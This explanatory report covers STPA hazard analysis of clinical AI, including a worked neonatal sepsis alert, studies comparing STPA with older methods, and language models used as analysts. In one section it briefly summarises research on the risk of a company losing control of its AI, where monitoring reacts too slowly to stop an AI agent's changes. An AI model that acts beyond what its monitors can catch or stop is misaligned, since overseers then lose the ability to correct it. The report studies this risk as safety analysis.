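- The regulator decides whether the supplier may sell the alert and on what conditions. Its feedback is test results and reports of incidents.
- The supplier installs updates and keeps the software running. Its feedback is error logs from the hospital.
- Hospital managers set staffing levels, the alert threshold and the rules for answering alerts. Their feedback is a monthly report on response times and late treatments.
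- The doctor orders tests and starts or stops antibiotics. The feedback comes from the nurse's findings and the laboratory.
- The alert software directs the nurse to a baby. Its feedback is the monitor readings.
- The nurse examines the baby and gives the drugs. The feedback is what the nurse sees at the bedside.

In the STPA diagram, the software is above the nurse because hospital rules require the nurse to answer its alerts. An arrow from one controller to another means that the first can send the second an instruction, and analysts do not assume that the second will obey it.

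Drawing the structure already exposes a gap in the supplier's information. The supplier should notice if the model gets worse, but to do that it needs to know which alerts were right and which infections the model missed. Those diagnoses are in the hospital's records, while the error logs show only whether the software ran. The supplier could therefore keep a failing model in service for months without noticing.

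Leveson and Thomas also warn about feedback that goes to someone who cannot act on it. In the Children's Hospital Association's *Making AI Actionable in the NICU* (2026), a Stanford researcher recalls that clinicians shown a prediction nearly always replied, "Well, what do you want me to do about that?" His team then started from what a specialist in newborn care can change, such as ventilator settings, nutrition and certain medications. The Utrecht model has the same problem. One of its developers, who blogs as road2cepas, reports in *The Honest Problem* (2026) that nobody was using it to care for babies as of spring 2026. The developer thinks the hard question is what to do with a prediction. The fictional hospital's 30-minute rule answers part of this question, since the nurse at least knows to go and look.

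### Step 3: unsafe control actions

The analyst now checks each action in the control structure for the four types of unsafe control action: the action can be missing, wrong, mistimed (too early, too late or out of order) or last the wrong length of time. Leveson and Thomas say these four types are provably complete, although each can contain several cases. For example, an order for antibiotics can be wrong because the dose is too small. Duration matters only for actions that continue, such as a course of treatment, not for a single alert.

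A full entry has five parts: the controller, the type, the action, the context and the hazard. In "the doctor orders antibiotics when nobody has examined the baby", the context is "when nobody has examined the baby". Without that clause, the entry would label as unsafe an order that is often necessary. The context must describe the actual situation. What the doctor believed about the baby belongs in step 4, where the analyst looks for causes.

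The table gives one example of each type, with a possible cause. The constraints follow patterns that Thomas suggests, such as "must do this when" and "must do this within".

| Type | Unsafe control action and hazard | Possible cause | Constraint on the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The software sends no alert when a baby shows early signs of sepsis (late treatment) | The baby is near its due date, and the designers trained the model on much less mature babies | The software must alert the nurse when a baby shows early signs of sepsis |
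| Wrong | The doctor orders antibiotics when nobody has examined the baby (needless antibiotics) | The screen reads "high risk of sepsis" without showing how often alerts are false, so the doctor takes it for a diagnosis | The doctor must not order antibiotics before someone has examined the baby |
| Mistimed | The nurse examines a baby with sepsis more than 30 minutes after the alert (late treatment) | After a run of false alerts, the nurse finishes another task first | The nurse must examine the baby within 30 minutes of an alert |
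| Wrong duration | The doctor continues antibiotics after tests have ruled out infection (needless antibiotics) | The laboratory sends the result to a doctor who has gone off duty | The doctor must stop antibiotics within four hours of a result that rules out infection |

An unsafe control action stays on the list even if a safeguard exists. A nurse may well notice a sick baby without an alert, but the nurse could be busy, so the designers should still try to make sure the alert is sent.

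This step can also expose mistakes in step 1. A doctor who stops antibiotics while a baby still has sepsis endangers the baby, but this action matches no hazard on the list because the late treatment hazard covers only babies who have not started antibiotics. The analyst has to reword the hazard, for example as "a baby with sepsis is without antibiotics more than two hours after the first signs", and then change the constraint to match.

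### Step 4: loss scenarios

The causes in the table are only starting points. Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake in step 4 is to list single factors, such as "sensor failure". They ask for scenarios that explain how factors combine, because losses often result from several factors together.

The analyst might write this scenario for the late examination. At three in the morning, an alert sounds for a baby with sepsis. The nurse is feeding another baby and has answered nine false alerts since the previous morning. The nurse's handheld device shows the score but not that it has doubled since midnight. Expecting another false alert, the nurse finishes the feed and reaches the baby after 50 minutes. The doctor agrees that the baby needs antibiotics, and the team starts them 80 minutes after the nurse's arrival. The baby has waited 130 minutes, ten more than the limit.

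The 80 minutes is the St. Louis study's median time from the start of a bedside meeting to the first dose for babies with sepsis. For babies without sepsis, the median was 60 minutes. If the response takes 80 minutes, the fictional ward has 40 minutes to notice an alert, examine the baby and call the doctor.

Leveson and Thomas give four kinds of reason why a controller might act unsafely: a physical failure, a flawed way of deciding, an unsafe instruction from another controller, or a mistaken belief about the situation. The nurse had a mistaken belief about this baby. But only about 1% of alerts on the ward are true, so a nurse who expects a false alert is usually right, and retraining would probably achieve little. The designers could do more by showing how the score has changed, and the managers could do more by making sure a second nurse is free.

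Studies of real nurses make the scenario believable. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (2017), 56 neonatal nurses answered a survey about the alarms on their ward. Most believed critical alarms were usually relevant, yet only 23% said they responded by going straight to the patient's room. Nurses described first checking their handheld devices and considering what they knew about the baby, which can be sensible. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* (2024) cites research in which alarm fatigue, the tendency to stop responding after too many alarms, increased as the share of false alarms rose from 30% to 70%, compared with about 99% on the fictional ward.

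Analysts also need scenarios in which everyone does the right thing but the action fails. For example, the doctor orders antibiotics in time, but the nurse cannot get a line into the baby's tiny vein, and the only colleague who could help is at another emergency. No improvement to the alert would prevent this delay.

### Fewer false alerts or fewer missed cases

A lower threshold helps meet the constraint on late treatment because the software misses fewer babies, but it also produces more alerts, which makes the constraint on alert overload harder to meet. Kumar and colleagues compared two thresholds for their score in babies whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis.

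| Threshold | Babies flagged | Flagged babies with sepsis | Flagged babies without sepsis | Sepsis cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 47 | 15 | 32 | 6 of 21 |
| 6.0 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 16 of 21 |

Moving from the lower threshold to the higher one would avoid 24 false alarms and miss 10 more cases. Kumar and colleagues preferred the lower threshold, partly because the babies it left unflagged had a low rate of sepsis. But they were sorting babies at the bedside, and a hospital that checks every baby hourly would have many more false alerts.

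Suppose a lower threshold on the fictional ward raises detection from 90% to 95% but cuts specificity to 96%. The ward now gets 19.2 false alerts a day, which take 4.8 hours of nursing time. Before the change, the ward detected and responded in time to 54% of cases (90% × 60%). If the extra work reduces timely response from 60% to below about 57% (54% ÷ 95%), the ward will catch fewer cases in time than before.

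A higher threshold might reduce detection to 80% and raise specificity to 99.5%, leaving 2.4 false alerts a day. If nurses then acted in time on 75% of true alerts, the ward would catch 60% of cases, up from 54%, even though the model would detect fewer. Testing the model alone can't show whether timely response would improve that much, so the hospital would have to try both thresholds and measure how often nurses act in time.

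Designers can also reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats for several hours. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) estimates that silencing them for eight hours would substantially cut the number of alerts, although most of the remaining alerts would still be false. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) reports substantially fewer repeats with a four-hour silence.

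But a fixed silence conflicts with the two-hour limit. Suppose a false alert sounds at noon, the nurse finds nothing wrong, and the baby develops sepsis at one o'clock. With an eight-hour silence, the software could not sound another alert until eight in the evening, and even with a four-hour silence it could not do so until four. The designers could allow an alert during the silence if the score rises sharply, though this would produce some extra alerts. They could also set different thresholds for babies of different ages, since Kumar and colleagues concluded that no single threshold suited all of them.

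### Who is responsible for each condition

Finally, the analyst assigns each condition to whoever can do most to change it. For example, hospital managers choose the threshold because they know how many alerts their nurses can answer, but the designers have to tell them how each setting affects detection and false alerts. A different contract could change some of the assignments.

Nobody is responsible for three conditions. The contract does not require the hospital to tell the supplier about missed cases. Nobody is assigned to check whether staff examine babies less carefully once they have an alert. Existing rules may not fill that gap. Hagiwara and colleagues note that European medical device regulations, which predate the widespread use of AI, give limited guidance on risks from the way clinicians and AI interact. Antibiotic overuse also encourages resistant bacteria, which can spread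 between hospitals, and no single hospital can stop them.

| Condition | Assigned to | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses babies with sepsis | Designer | Improve the data and the model |
| The model works less well as babies mature | Designer | Set thresholds by age and state which babies the alert suits |
| The screen does not show how often alerts are false or whether the score is rising | Designer | Change the screen |
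| Silencing hides a new infection | Designer | Let a rising score break the silence |
| The threshold causes too many false alerts or missed cases | Hospital | Choose a setting that its staff can cope with |
| A monitor's sensor comes loose | Hospital | Check sensors and repair monitors |
| No nurse is free to answer an alert | Hospital | Change staffing and arrange cover |
| A doctor orders antibiotics without an examination | Hospital | Require an examination first |
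| A baby waits for its first dose after the doctor orders it | Hospital | Keep drugs and skilled staff close at hand |
| Antibiotics continue after tests rule out infection | Hospital | Send results to the doctor on duty |
| Hospital staff look at data they have no right to see | Hospital | Restrict and review access |
| An update changes how the model behaves | Supplier | Test each version and warn the hospital before installing it |
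| The software stops without anyone noticing | Supplier | Send a warning when scores stop arriving |
| Data leak from the supplier's servers | Supplier | Secure the servers and report leaks |
| The alert goes on sale without evidence for older babies | Regulator | Require the evidence or restrict the alert's use |
| Missed cases never reach the supplier | Unassigned | The contract could require the hospital to report them |
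| Staff examine babies less carefully because they have an alert | Unassigned | The hospital could measure this, or the regulator could require it |
| Resistant bacteria spread between hospitals | Unassigned | Health authorities could track antibiotic use across hospitals |

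## How well system-level analysis finds hazards

On the fictional ward, STPA found hazards that no test of the sepsis model would have shown, such as nurses having more alerts than they could answer. But an experienced nurse might have thought of that hazard without using STPA. To show that STPA is worth the effort, its supporters need evidence that it finds hazards engineers would otherwise miss, and preferably that fewer people are harmed as a result.

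Its main alternatives are two older methods, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis. In FMEA, analysts take each component in turn, ask how it might fail and trace what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from one unwanted event and work back through the combinations of faults that could cause it, joining them with "and" and "or". An FMEA of the ward might start with a loose sensor and arrive at a missed infection, which is where a fault tree would start.

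Leveson objects that both concentrate on things that fail, so analysts can overlook accidents like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in which nothing failed. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) applied an early version of STPA to TCAS, the aircraft collision avoidance system, partly because the research organisation MITRE had already produced a first-rate fault tree for it. Leveson found the STPA analysis more complete, but this is weak evidence because she had invented STPA and also judged the result.

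### An experiment with students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared the three methods in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, using 21 students at the University of Stuttgart with little experience of safety analysis. They randomly split the students into three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or TCAS. After two hours of training in a method, a group had two hours to list the safety requirements for the system's software.

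| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements listed | 44.3% | 32.6% | 23.1% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 70.0% | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had no reference list of the real hazards, so they measured each group's list against everything the three methods had produced. The shares in the first row add up to 100%, so STPA's share shows only that the groups using it wrote the longest lists. The figures don't measure how many real hazards each group missed or how many of its entries were useful.

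STPA also took the longest. It took 23% more time than FMEA and produced 36% more requirements. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours, so they might have listed more with more time. The differences in list length were statistically significant, but they rest on only three group reports for each method.

The researchers had some stake in the outcome. One of the three people who piloted the experiment was developing software for STPA, and Wang and Wagner (2018) say they proposed STPA for fast-moving software projects in 2016. The categories for sorting the requirements came partly from Leveson's book, so they may have favoured her method. But the students did not know what the researchers expected to find, and they rated the three methods about equally easy to use.

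### The pump that switched itself off

A harder test is whether analysts can find the cause of a real incident they haven't been told about. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) ran such a test because its members, which include power companies, found the older methods less effective than they wanted for digital controls. EPRI was looking for a method that worked, and it had no obvious reason to favour STPA. *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013) records the discussion in which EPRI's team described the test to advisers of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

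The incident involved a pump that uses a steam turbine to force cooling water into a reactor. When operators started it in a routine test, it switched itself off, and it did so again each time they tried. This is what happened:

1. Steam leaked past a closed valve, so the turbine was already turning at about 700 revolutions per minute.
2. The operators pressed the start button, and the valve began to open.
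3. A switch was due to tell the control software that somebody wanted the pump, but only once the valve was 17% open.
4. The turbine, with its head start, reached 1,000 revolutions per minute before that signal arrived.
5. The designers had written the software to protect the turbine from running out of control, so at that speed and without a signal it cut off the steam.

The turbine could not have reached that speed in time from a standstill. The control room showed water flow but not the turbine's speed, so the operators could not see what was wrong. Everything apart from the leak worked as designed.

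EPRI's engineers gave a diagram of the system to John Thomas and Blandine Antoine, two researchers at MIT, without telling them about the incident. Three days later, the pair came back with a list of things that could make the pump misbehave. The list included what the plant had named as the root cause, a late signal from the valve switch. Bruce Geddes, who presented the test for EPRI, said he was shocked. He thought neither an FMEA nor a fault tree would have shown how the pump switched itself off.

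The result is impressive because Thomas and Antoine had no hindsight to help them. But it concerns a single incident, and a long list is more likely than a short one to contain the right answer. Thomas worked in Leveson's laboratory and later presented the test as a success for STPA, in slides titled *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (Thomas, 2018). The entries on his slide attribute a late signal to a misaligned switch, a switch set too high or a slow valve, and none mentions a turbine that is already turning. The analysts had found the right signal using STPA, but an engineer would still have had to work out why it came too late. Geddes's remark about the other methods was also only a judgement. In a fair comparison, people equally skilled in FMEA and fault trees would have had the same diagram and the same three days.

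An older method did better in another of EPRI's cases. Technicians replacing a broken communications module had dropped a screw, which short-circuited the backplane, the board that the modules plug into. The short circuit disabled a second module, and the plant lost two of its cooling-water pumps and shut down. Engineers with some 30 years' experience of FMEA had not listed a failed backplane. They found it with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry in which a team uses guide words to ask how each part might depart from its designers' intentions. The engineers knew about the shutdown and were looking for its cause, so this was not a blind test. EPRI recommended combining methods, such as a fault tree for the plant and STPA for the digital controls.

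John Stetkar, one of the NRC's advisers, called STPA "nothing more than a truth table", a list of every combination of conditions. He said a person still had to decide whether each combination was hazardous, and would lose interest after a few dozen rows. He also said that designers of diesel generators had learned 50 years earlier to bypass this kind of protection when starting a diesel. Thomas replied that the table was only half of STPA and that analysts could reduce it to about seven rows in this case. He agreed that the result depends on the analyst, and described the method as a way to help an experienced engineer avoid missing anything. Stetkar's example suggests that a designer with the right experience would not have needed STPA. But the pump's designers evidently lacked that experience, and so will many people who build new kinds of system.

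### Nearly 500 unsafe actions in a radiotherapy clinic

Hospitals have also used STPA on highly automated equipment. In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff scan the patient during the treatment session and use the scan to make a new treatment plan. Massachusetts General Hospital installed a machine for this called Ethos, which analysts at other hospitals describe as AI-driven. A team of physicists and dosimetrists (who plan radiation doses) spent a year working out what could go wrong. Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*.

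The team identified 119 control actions and 496 ways they could be unsafe. It judged that existing checks would catch 257 of these and gave priority to the other 239. Most of the 496 arose in interactions between users and the system, and relatively few came from failures of the system itself. The most common causes were distraction or forgetting a step, rushing, and poor training. For example, instructions for positioning a patient do not transfer from the hospital's record system, and a therapist might not know where to enter them in Ethos. Testing the planning software would not reveal this problem.

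The clinic's remedies mostly involved people. Only trained staff may take part, a physicist leads a short team meeting before each session, and a second physicist reviews the treatment afterwards. The team chose more automation less often than any other remedy.

Foote and colleagues add that in over 600 treatment sessions, staff have not seen any unsafe control action that was missing from the list. This is limited evidence that the list is complete. The analysis continued through the first year of treatments and drew on what the team learned from them, so the team may have added some problems only after they occurred. Staff can also report only what they notice. Even if they noticed everything, seeing no unlisted actions in 600 sessions would not rule out a rate as high as 1 in 200, because the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3 ÷ 600.

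Foote and colleagues cite a follow-up to an FMEA of the same type of machine at another hospital. Its analysts reviewed a year of safety reports and found several failures they had not anticipated. They also found that some of their original concerns did not apply. This comparison may overstate STPA's advantage, because the FMEA team had finished its list before checking it against events.

### Long lists and no probabilities

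*A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* (Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) found 108 unsafe control actions for a different adaptive radiotherapy machine, less than a quarter of the Massachusetts total. Its diagram was simpler, with 21 control actions instead of 119, so the lower total does not mean that the machine was safer or the analysis worse. It found slightly more unsafe control actions for each control action in the diagram (5.1 compared with 4.2). It also followed a version of Leveson's boundary rule, concentrating on what the hospital department controlled and treating the manufacturer's software as a black box. The number of hazards on a list therefore depends heavily on how finely the analysts divide the system, which is another reason not to judge a method by the length of its lists.

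Hindmarsh and colleagues identified 595 scenarios that might cause the 108 unsafe control actions they had found. They say it is generally accepted that STPA produces too many scenarios to deal with at once. They asked the clinical staff to rate how interesting each scenario was, giving weight to those that were new, hard to prevent or not covered by existing checks, and selected 61 to take further. The risk is that staff may rate a familiar but deadly hazard as uninteresting, so it gets left out.

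STPA helps little with this choice because it gives no probabilities. In FMEA, analysts score each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect, then combine the scores to rank the failures. With fault trees, engineers can calculate the probability of the unwanted event if they know the probabilities of the faults beneath it. On the neonatal ward, the choice between a better model and a faster response depended on detection and response rates, which STPA could not provide.

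Defenders reply that such numbers often do not exist. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* finds no basis for estimating the probability that a company loses control of its AI, because there has never been a catastrophic case to count, there is no agreed way to break such an event into steps, and tests of how inclined models are to misbehave are still immature. These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure for that risk, but they do not justify omitting numbers on a hospital ward, where staff can count false alerts and late treatments. There, STPA can identify what to measure, and the measurements can then determine which scenarios to tackle first.

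### Different analysts, different hazards

The choice of method also affects what analysts find. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applied three system-level methods to the same generic AI company. STPA highlighted delays, such as monitoring that reacts too slowly to stop an AI agent's changes. A method for studying everyday variation in how people work showed how safeguards could erode gradually without any single control failing. The third method looks for gaps in a design's early documents. It showed that AI companies' published safety frameworks and the relevant laws named someone who could expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody who could cut it back. Someone inside a company may have that power without the public knowing.

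The researchers did not test system-level analysis against component methods, because they had ruled out FMEA and fault trees in advance as unsuited to dangers that arise from interactions. They accept that other analysts would plausibly find different hazards, but say the methods are meant to make analysts' judgements open to audit, not to eliminate them. Foote and colleagues also cannot guarantee that another team would have reached the same results, although a second physicist reviewed each step.

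Written records make an analysis easier to challenge. A reviewer can ask why an arrow is missing from the diagram or why the analysts judged an action to be safe. But the reviewer has to know enough to ask, and the NRC has found this difficult. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) describes seminars and workshops that introduced 59 of the regulator's staff to STPA. Thomas reports that participants found real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked, and that a small team with varied backgrounds could achieve consistent results. He co-wrote the STPA handbook and led the investigation, which relied heavily on participants' feedback.

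NRC staff were more cautious in the report's section on next steps. They noted that the quality of an analysis depends on the competence of the people who do it, and that the NRC had no criteria for judging them or their results. A company could therefore submit a fully documented analysis that the NRC was not equipped to assess.

One way to assess completeness is to have two teams analyse the same system separately. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards and the other lists 30, with 20 on both lists. The estimated total is:

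> 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60 hazards

Together the teams found 50 (40 + 30 − 20), so about 10 remain. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. But teams with the same training tend to overlook the same things, so the number missed would probably be higher. Even so, a small overlap would be a clear sign that neither list was close to complete.

### Language models as analysts

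Most software companies have neither the time nor the expertise for a year of meetings. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) propose having a language model do much of the analysis. They tried this on an app that recommends hiking trails, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now well behind the best models. They prompted it to suggest people and organisations the app might affect, what each could lose, and what hazards could lead to those losses.

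The results covered 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. The model analysed the losses in a few minutes for less than $2. It then helped the researchers merge similar hazards into 50, while they decided how finely to distinguish them. Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated many of these without a systematic analysis. One was that the app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions.

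Fifty hazards is still several times the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend, and some entries would fail their checks. "System lacks a centralized dashboard" would fail because it describes a missing safeguard. The researchers deliberately counted losses well beyond safety, so the list also includes a failure to personalise recommendations.

People checked the output by reading it. Hong and colleagues chose three hazards to pursue, then adopted, changed or combined the safeguards the model had suggested for them. When they went on to look for unsafe control actions, they realised their plan for monitoring the app was naive because it didn't ensure that anyone would look at the dashboard. This finding was useful, and it came from working through STPA's later steps instead of stopping at the list. But they were illustrating their own proposal, and an illustration cannot establish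 how often the model invents irrelevant hazards or misses important ones.

Newer models would probably write better lists of hazards. They would also make it easy to produce thousands of plausible entries, and somebody would still have to decide which ones mattered. Comparing a model's list with the work of an independent expert team, or with incidents the model could not have read about, would be a stronger check than having the model's users review it.

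### Longer lists and fewer injuries

None of these studies shows that STPA reduced the number of people harmed. Finding a hazard helps only if the hazard is real, it would otherwise have gone unaddressed, someone acts on it, and the remedy works. The student experiment measured the length and variety of lists. EPRI's test also showed that one entry on a list matched a real cause, but the plant had already fixed that problem.

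Foote and colleagues came closest to measuring results, because their clinic implemented its remedies. They could not tell how much these reduced errors, because the clinic was changing its procedures and updating the analysis at the same time. They considered it essential to make improvements as soon as staff suggested them, which is understandable when patients are already being treated.

Serious accidents are also too rare for one clinic to measure a change in their rate. Suppose one session in 1,000 goes badly wrong and the remedies halve that rate. Researchers would need about 47,000 sessions with the remedies and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. More common problems are easier to study, and if one session in five ran late, about 200 sessions in each group would be enough to detect a halving. A group of hospitals could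 introduce the remedies at different times and compare their delays, though fewer delays would not prove that there were fewer injuries.

Online services offer another opportunity to test system-level analysis, since their outages can be frequent enough to count. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), an article in a magazine published by the computing association USENIX, describes how Google uses STAMP to make its services more resilient. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such services running. The article argues that engineers need systems theory to anticipate failures in one of the largest codebases in history. Falzone and Treynor Sloss have a stake in the method because they made Google's public case for it.

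Expertise has been a constraint at Google too. In Google's first STPA class, the seven students each brought a different software system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful feedback. The company later taught developers to begin the analysis before an expert joined them. *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026) reports that one engineer has spent five years applying STPA and a related method for investigating accidents to dozens of Google's critical internal systems.

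Such long use suggests that Google's engineers find the method practical. To learn whether it prevents outages, the company could compare services that its engineers have analysed with similar ones that they have not. It would have to allow for the engineers probably having started with the most troublesome services, whose records might have improved anyway.

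## Conditions handed to the organisations that deploy AI

Safety on the neonatal ward depends partly on things the software's designers cannot change, such as whether the hospital puts a second nurse on the night shift. If the software's alert is safe only with that nurse there, the hospital needs to know, and somebody needs to notice if managers later move the nurse to another ward.

Designers can hand such a condition to the deployer in three steps:

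1. The designers record what they have assumed about how people will use the product.
2. The deployer accepts the assumption as a constraint on its own work and arranges to meet it.
3. Feedback shows the deployer and the designers whether the assumption still holds.

### From assumption to constraint

A handover relaxes Leveson's rule that designers assume the worst about everything outside the boundary. The worst case for an alert is that nobody answers it, and no alert can protect a baby if nobody comes. The designers have to assume something milder, such as a nurse arriving within 30 minutes. In the earlier notation, *h* is a state inside the boundary and *e* a state of the conditions outside it. Let *A* be the set of outside conditions in which the assumption holds. Then:

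Without a handover, *h* must not lead to a loss under any *e*. A handover limits this requirement to *e* in *A*, and the deployer must then keep *e* in *A*.

Designers make their task easier when they assume the deployer will meet a condition, but the product is then safe only while the deployer meets it. If the designers tell nobody about the assumption, the hazard remains and no one is working to prevent it.

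For the fictional ward, the handover might look like this:

| What the designers assume | Constraint on the hospital | How the hospital can meet it | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse reaches the baby within 30 minutes of an alert | Staff must answer every alert in time | Staffing, with cover for busy periods | Time from each alert to the examination |
| Nurses do not take silence to mean that a baby is well | Staff must keep checking babies without alerts | Instructions and training | Share of missed infections that staff notice themselves |
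| The alert threshold suits the ward | Somebody must review the threshold when the ward changes | A named owner | Number of alerts per nurse |
| The ward runs a version that somebody has tested | The hospital must not use an untested version | A contract that requires notice of updates | Installed version compared with tested version |
| The supplier hears about infections the alert missed | Staff must report them | Incident reports | Laboratory diagnoses compared with alerts |

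An assumption can become false even if nobody changes the software. Suppose the hospital expands the ward from 20 babies to 30, and the builders who add the beds have no reason to think about the alert. With the same model and threshold, false alerts rise from 9.6 a day to 14.4 (30 × 24 × 2%), and the time nurses spend on them rises from 2.4 hours a day to 3.6.

In *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of her book, Leveson traces many accidents to changes that broke an assumption in the original hazard analysis. She wants engineers to record these assumptions where people can easily find them when something changes. Her *Managing Operational Risk through an Assumption-Based Leading Safety Indicators Program* proposes leading indicators, which are warning signs that an assumption may be about to fail.

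Slides from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) give an example. Each of the two pilots has a flight director, a display that shows how to steer. The assumption is that the crew will switch both off together. If one stays on, the pilot who is flying may wrongly believe the automatic throttle is controlling the speed, and raise the nose when the aircraft is already slow. The indicator checks the assumption by comparing the two settings in recorded flight data. An airline that finds mismatches on routine flights can act before one contributes to a crash.

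### Instructions and training

Written instructions are the easiest way to hand over a condition, and training usually supplements them. Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025), in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, show how much a safety case can depend on both. They studied software from the company Paige that marks likely cancer on images of prostate biopsies, as one of three groups of British public hospitals was using it. They identified eight hazards, such as a missed cancer or a highlighted spot that is actually benign. The controls for all eight include instructions and user training. For seven, the instruction is that the pathologist should make the final decision.

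This assumes that pathologists will keep examining slides themselves. In an earlier study, the software correctly classed a slide as cancerous but highlighted a benign spot, and one pathologist changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign. Paige's software now also shows a map of all the suspicious tissue, which makes the single spot less misleading. Jia and colleagues rate the remaining danger as negligible, but say they would have to revise the rating if pathologists gradually stopped searching the rest of the slide. A hospital could watch for this by having a second pathologist reread a sample of slides on which the software had highlighted the wrong spot.

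Local arrangements can also create conditions that the designers did not foresee. To keep patients' identities from the software, the hospital's computers removed them before sending the images and matched the results to patients afterwards. A mistake in the matching could give one patient another's result, so the pathologist opens the results through a link unique to each patient. The link was introduced with the deployment, and the team later identified it as an extra control by comparing its own list with the developer's. Two of the seven researchers worked for Paige, so the team had access to that list but also a stake in concluding that the risks were acceptable.

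Even well-trained staff depart from instructions, often for good reasons. Dobbe notes that they may be short of time, or may have learned from experience how to run the system more safely than its designers expected. In either case, repeating the training would achieve little and might make things worse. The designers need to hear what staff are doing differently and decide whether to change the instruction or the product.

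### Four thousand rules without a clinical owner

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs the country's largest integrated health system, with 170 inpatient facilities and more than 1,300 outpatient ones. Its clinical decision support software shows doctors and nurses alerts, reminders and suggested orders. *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses STPA to examine how the department looks after this software within its new electronic record system, which it buys from Oracle.

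Most of the software consists of rules people have written, such as one that warns a doctor who orders a drug that conflicts with another. Groups of clinicians request rules, and a health IT team writes and repairs them. The VA has about 4,000 rules and three or four people to manage them, or 1,000 to 1,300 rules each. If each person spent 1,800 hours a year on rules alone, every rule would get less than two hours a year.

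The vendor supplies about a third of the rules but does not reliably tell the VA team when it updates them. Some of the VA's copies are several versions old. The team cannot edit the vendor's rules to suit local practice, so it writes extra rules to fill the gaps, and later vendor updates can conflict with these additions.

Nobody is responsible for checking whether a rule still benefits patients. Many clinical groups assume the health IT team owns the rules. The team writes and fixes them but does not follow changes in medical guidelines or measure how often alerts are false. In a few specialties, such as pharmacy, enthusiastic users have informally taken on some of this work.

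One rule shows why an owner matters. It copies a patient's latest weight into the field doctors use to calculate doses. Hospital ward staff value it because doctors often forget to enter the weight. But cancer specialists want the weight to stay fixed during chemotherapy, and when the rule changes it after a routine visit, staff have to review the treatment plan by hand. The rule works as intended, so fixing faults will not settle the conflict. Someone with authority over both groups has to decide what the rule should do.

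The VA collects data that could reveal such problems, but nobody is assigned to study it. Clinicians dismiss about 90% of alerts, though this figure includes messages whose only button is "OK". Detailed logs last only 30 days, so the team struggles to diagnose older faults. It usually learns of a broken rule when a clinician chooses to report it. Clinicians can easily report an alert that should not have appeared, but they may never notice that one is missing.

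The department records the reason for each rule when approving it, which many organisations fail to do. But nothing links that record to the rule in use, so someone who wants to change the rule years later may not find out why it exists.

Thomas and colleagues recommend giving the rules a formal owner, in a role that survives reorganisations and staff turnover. Naming a safety lead also helped Srinivasan and colleagues' teams of AI agents. Leveson, Thomas and colleagues add in a companion report, *A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology (HIT)*, that one person should have overall responsibility for safety and report directly to whoever runs the organisation. They found that unclear and scattered responsibility was a common factor in accidents across many industries. Because a named owner with no budget would change little, they want managers to assign responsibility,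 authority and accountability together.

The evidence comes largely from interviews, and the researchers do not claim to have found every hazard or measured how many patients the weaknesses harmed. They include Leveson and Thomas, who have long promoted STPA, and one of their recommendations is more hazard analysis. But the VA could easily correct most of the main findings, such as the size of the team and the 30-day logs, if they were wrong.

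### A boundary set by a deadline

Thomas and colleagues say they limited the system boundary so they could finish within their contract. They focused on clinicians, the groups that request rules, the health IT team and the software. Their diagram also includes the vendor, hospital administrators and regulators, but the analysis does not focus on them.

This boundary differs from the one Leveson's rule would give, because the VA is the vendor's customer and can negotiate over how it hears about updates, so it has some control over the late notices. The vendor was outside the study's focus, so the researchers could show that notices came late but not why. Part of their recommendation is to investigate further why the right teams do not hear about updates and whether those teams should ask instead of waiting. The researchers also found that the health IT team was too small, but did not study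 the administrators who decide its size.

Every analysis has a deadline and a budget, and a finished analysis of part of a system is more useful than an unfinished one of the whole. But readers may later assume that a condition was excluded because the designers could not control it, when in fact the analysts ran out of time. A record of excluded conditions can prevent this if it gives the reason for each exclusion. Somebody should return later to the conditions the analysts had no time for, and somebody other than the designers has to take on those the designers could not control.

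### From fixed rules to generative AI

Some of these findings carry over to AI better than others. Nobody can check a language model by reading it and comparing it with a medical guideline, as a clinician can with a rule, so its owner would have to test it on sample cases and repeat the tests after each update. An owner, notice of updates and usable feedback are at least as necessary for AI, because a model's text can stay fluent after its answers get worse.

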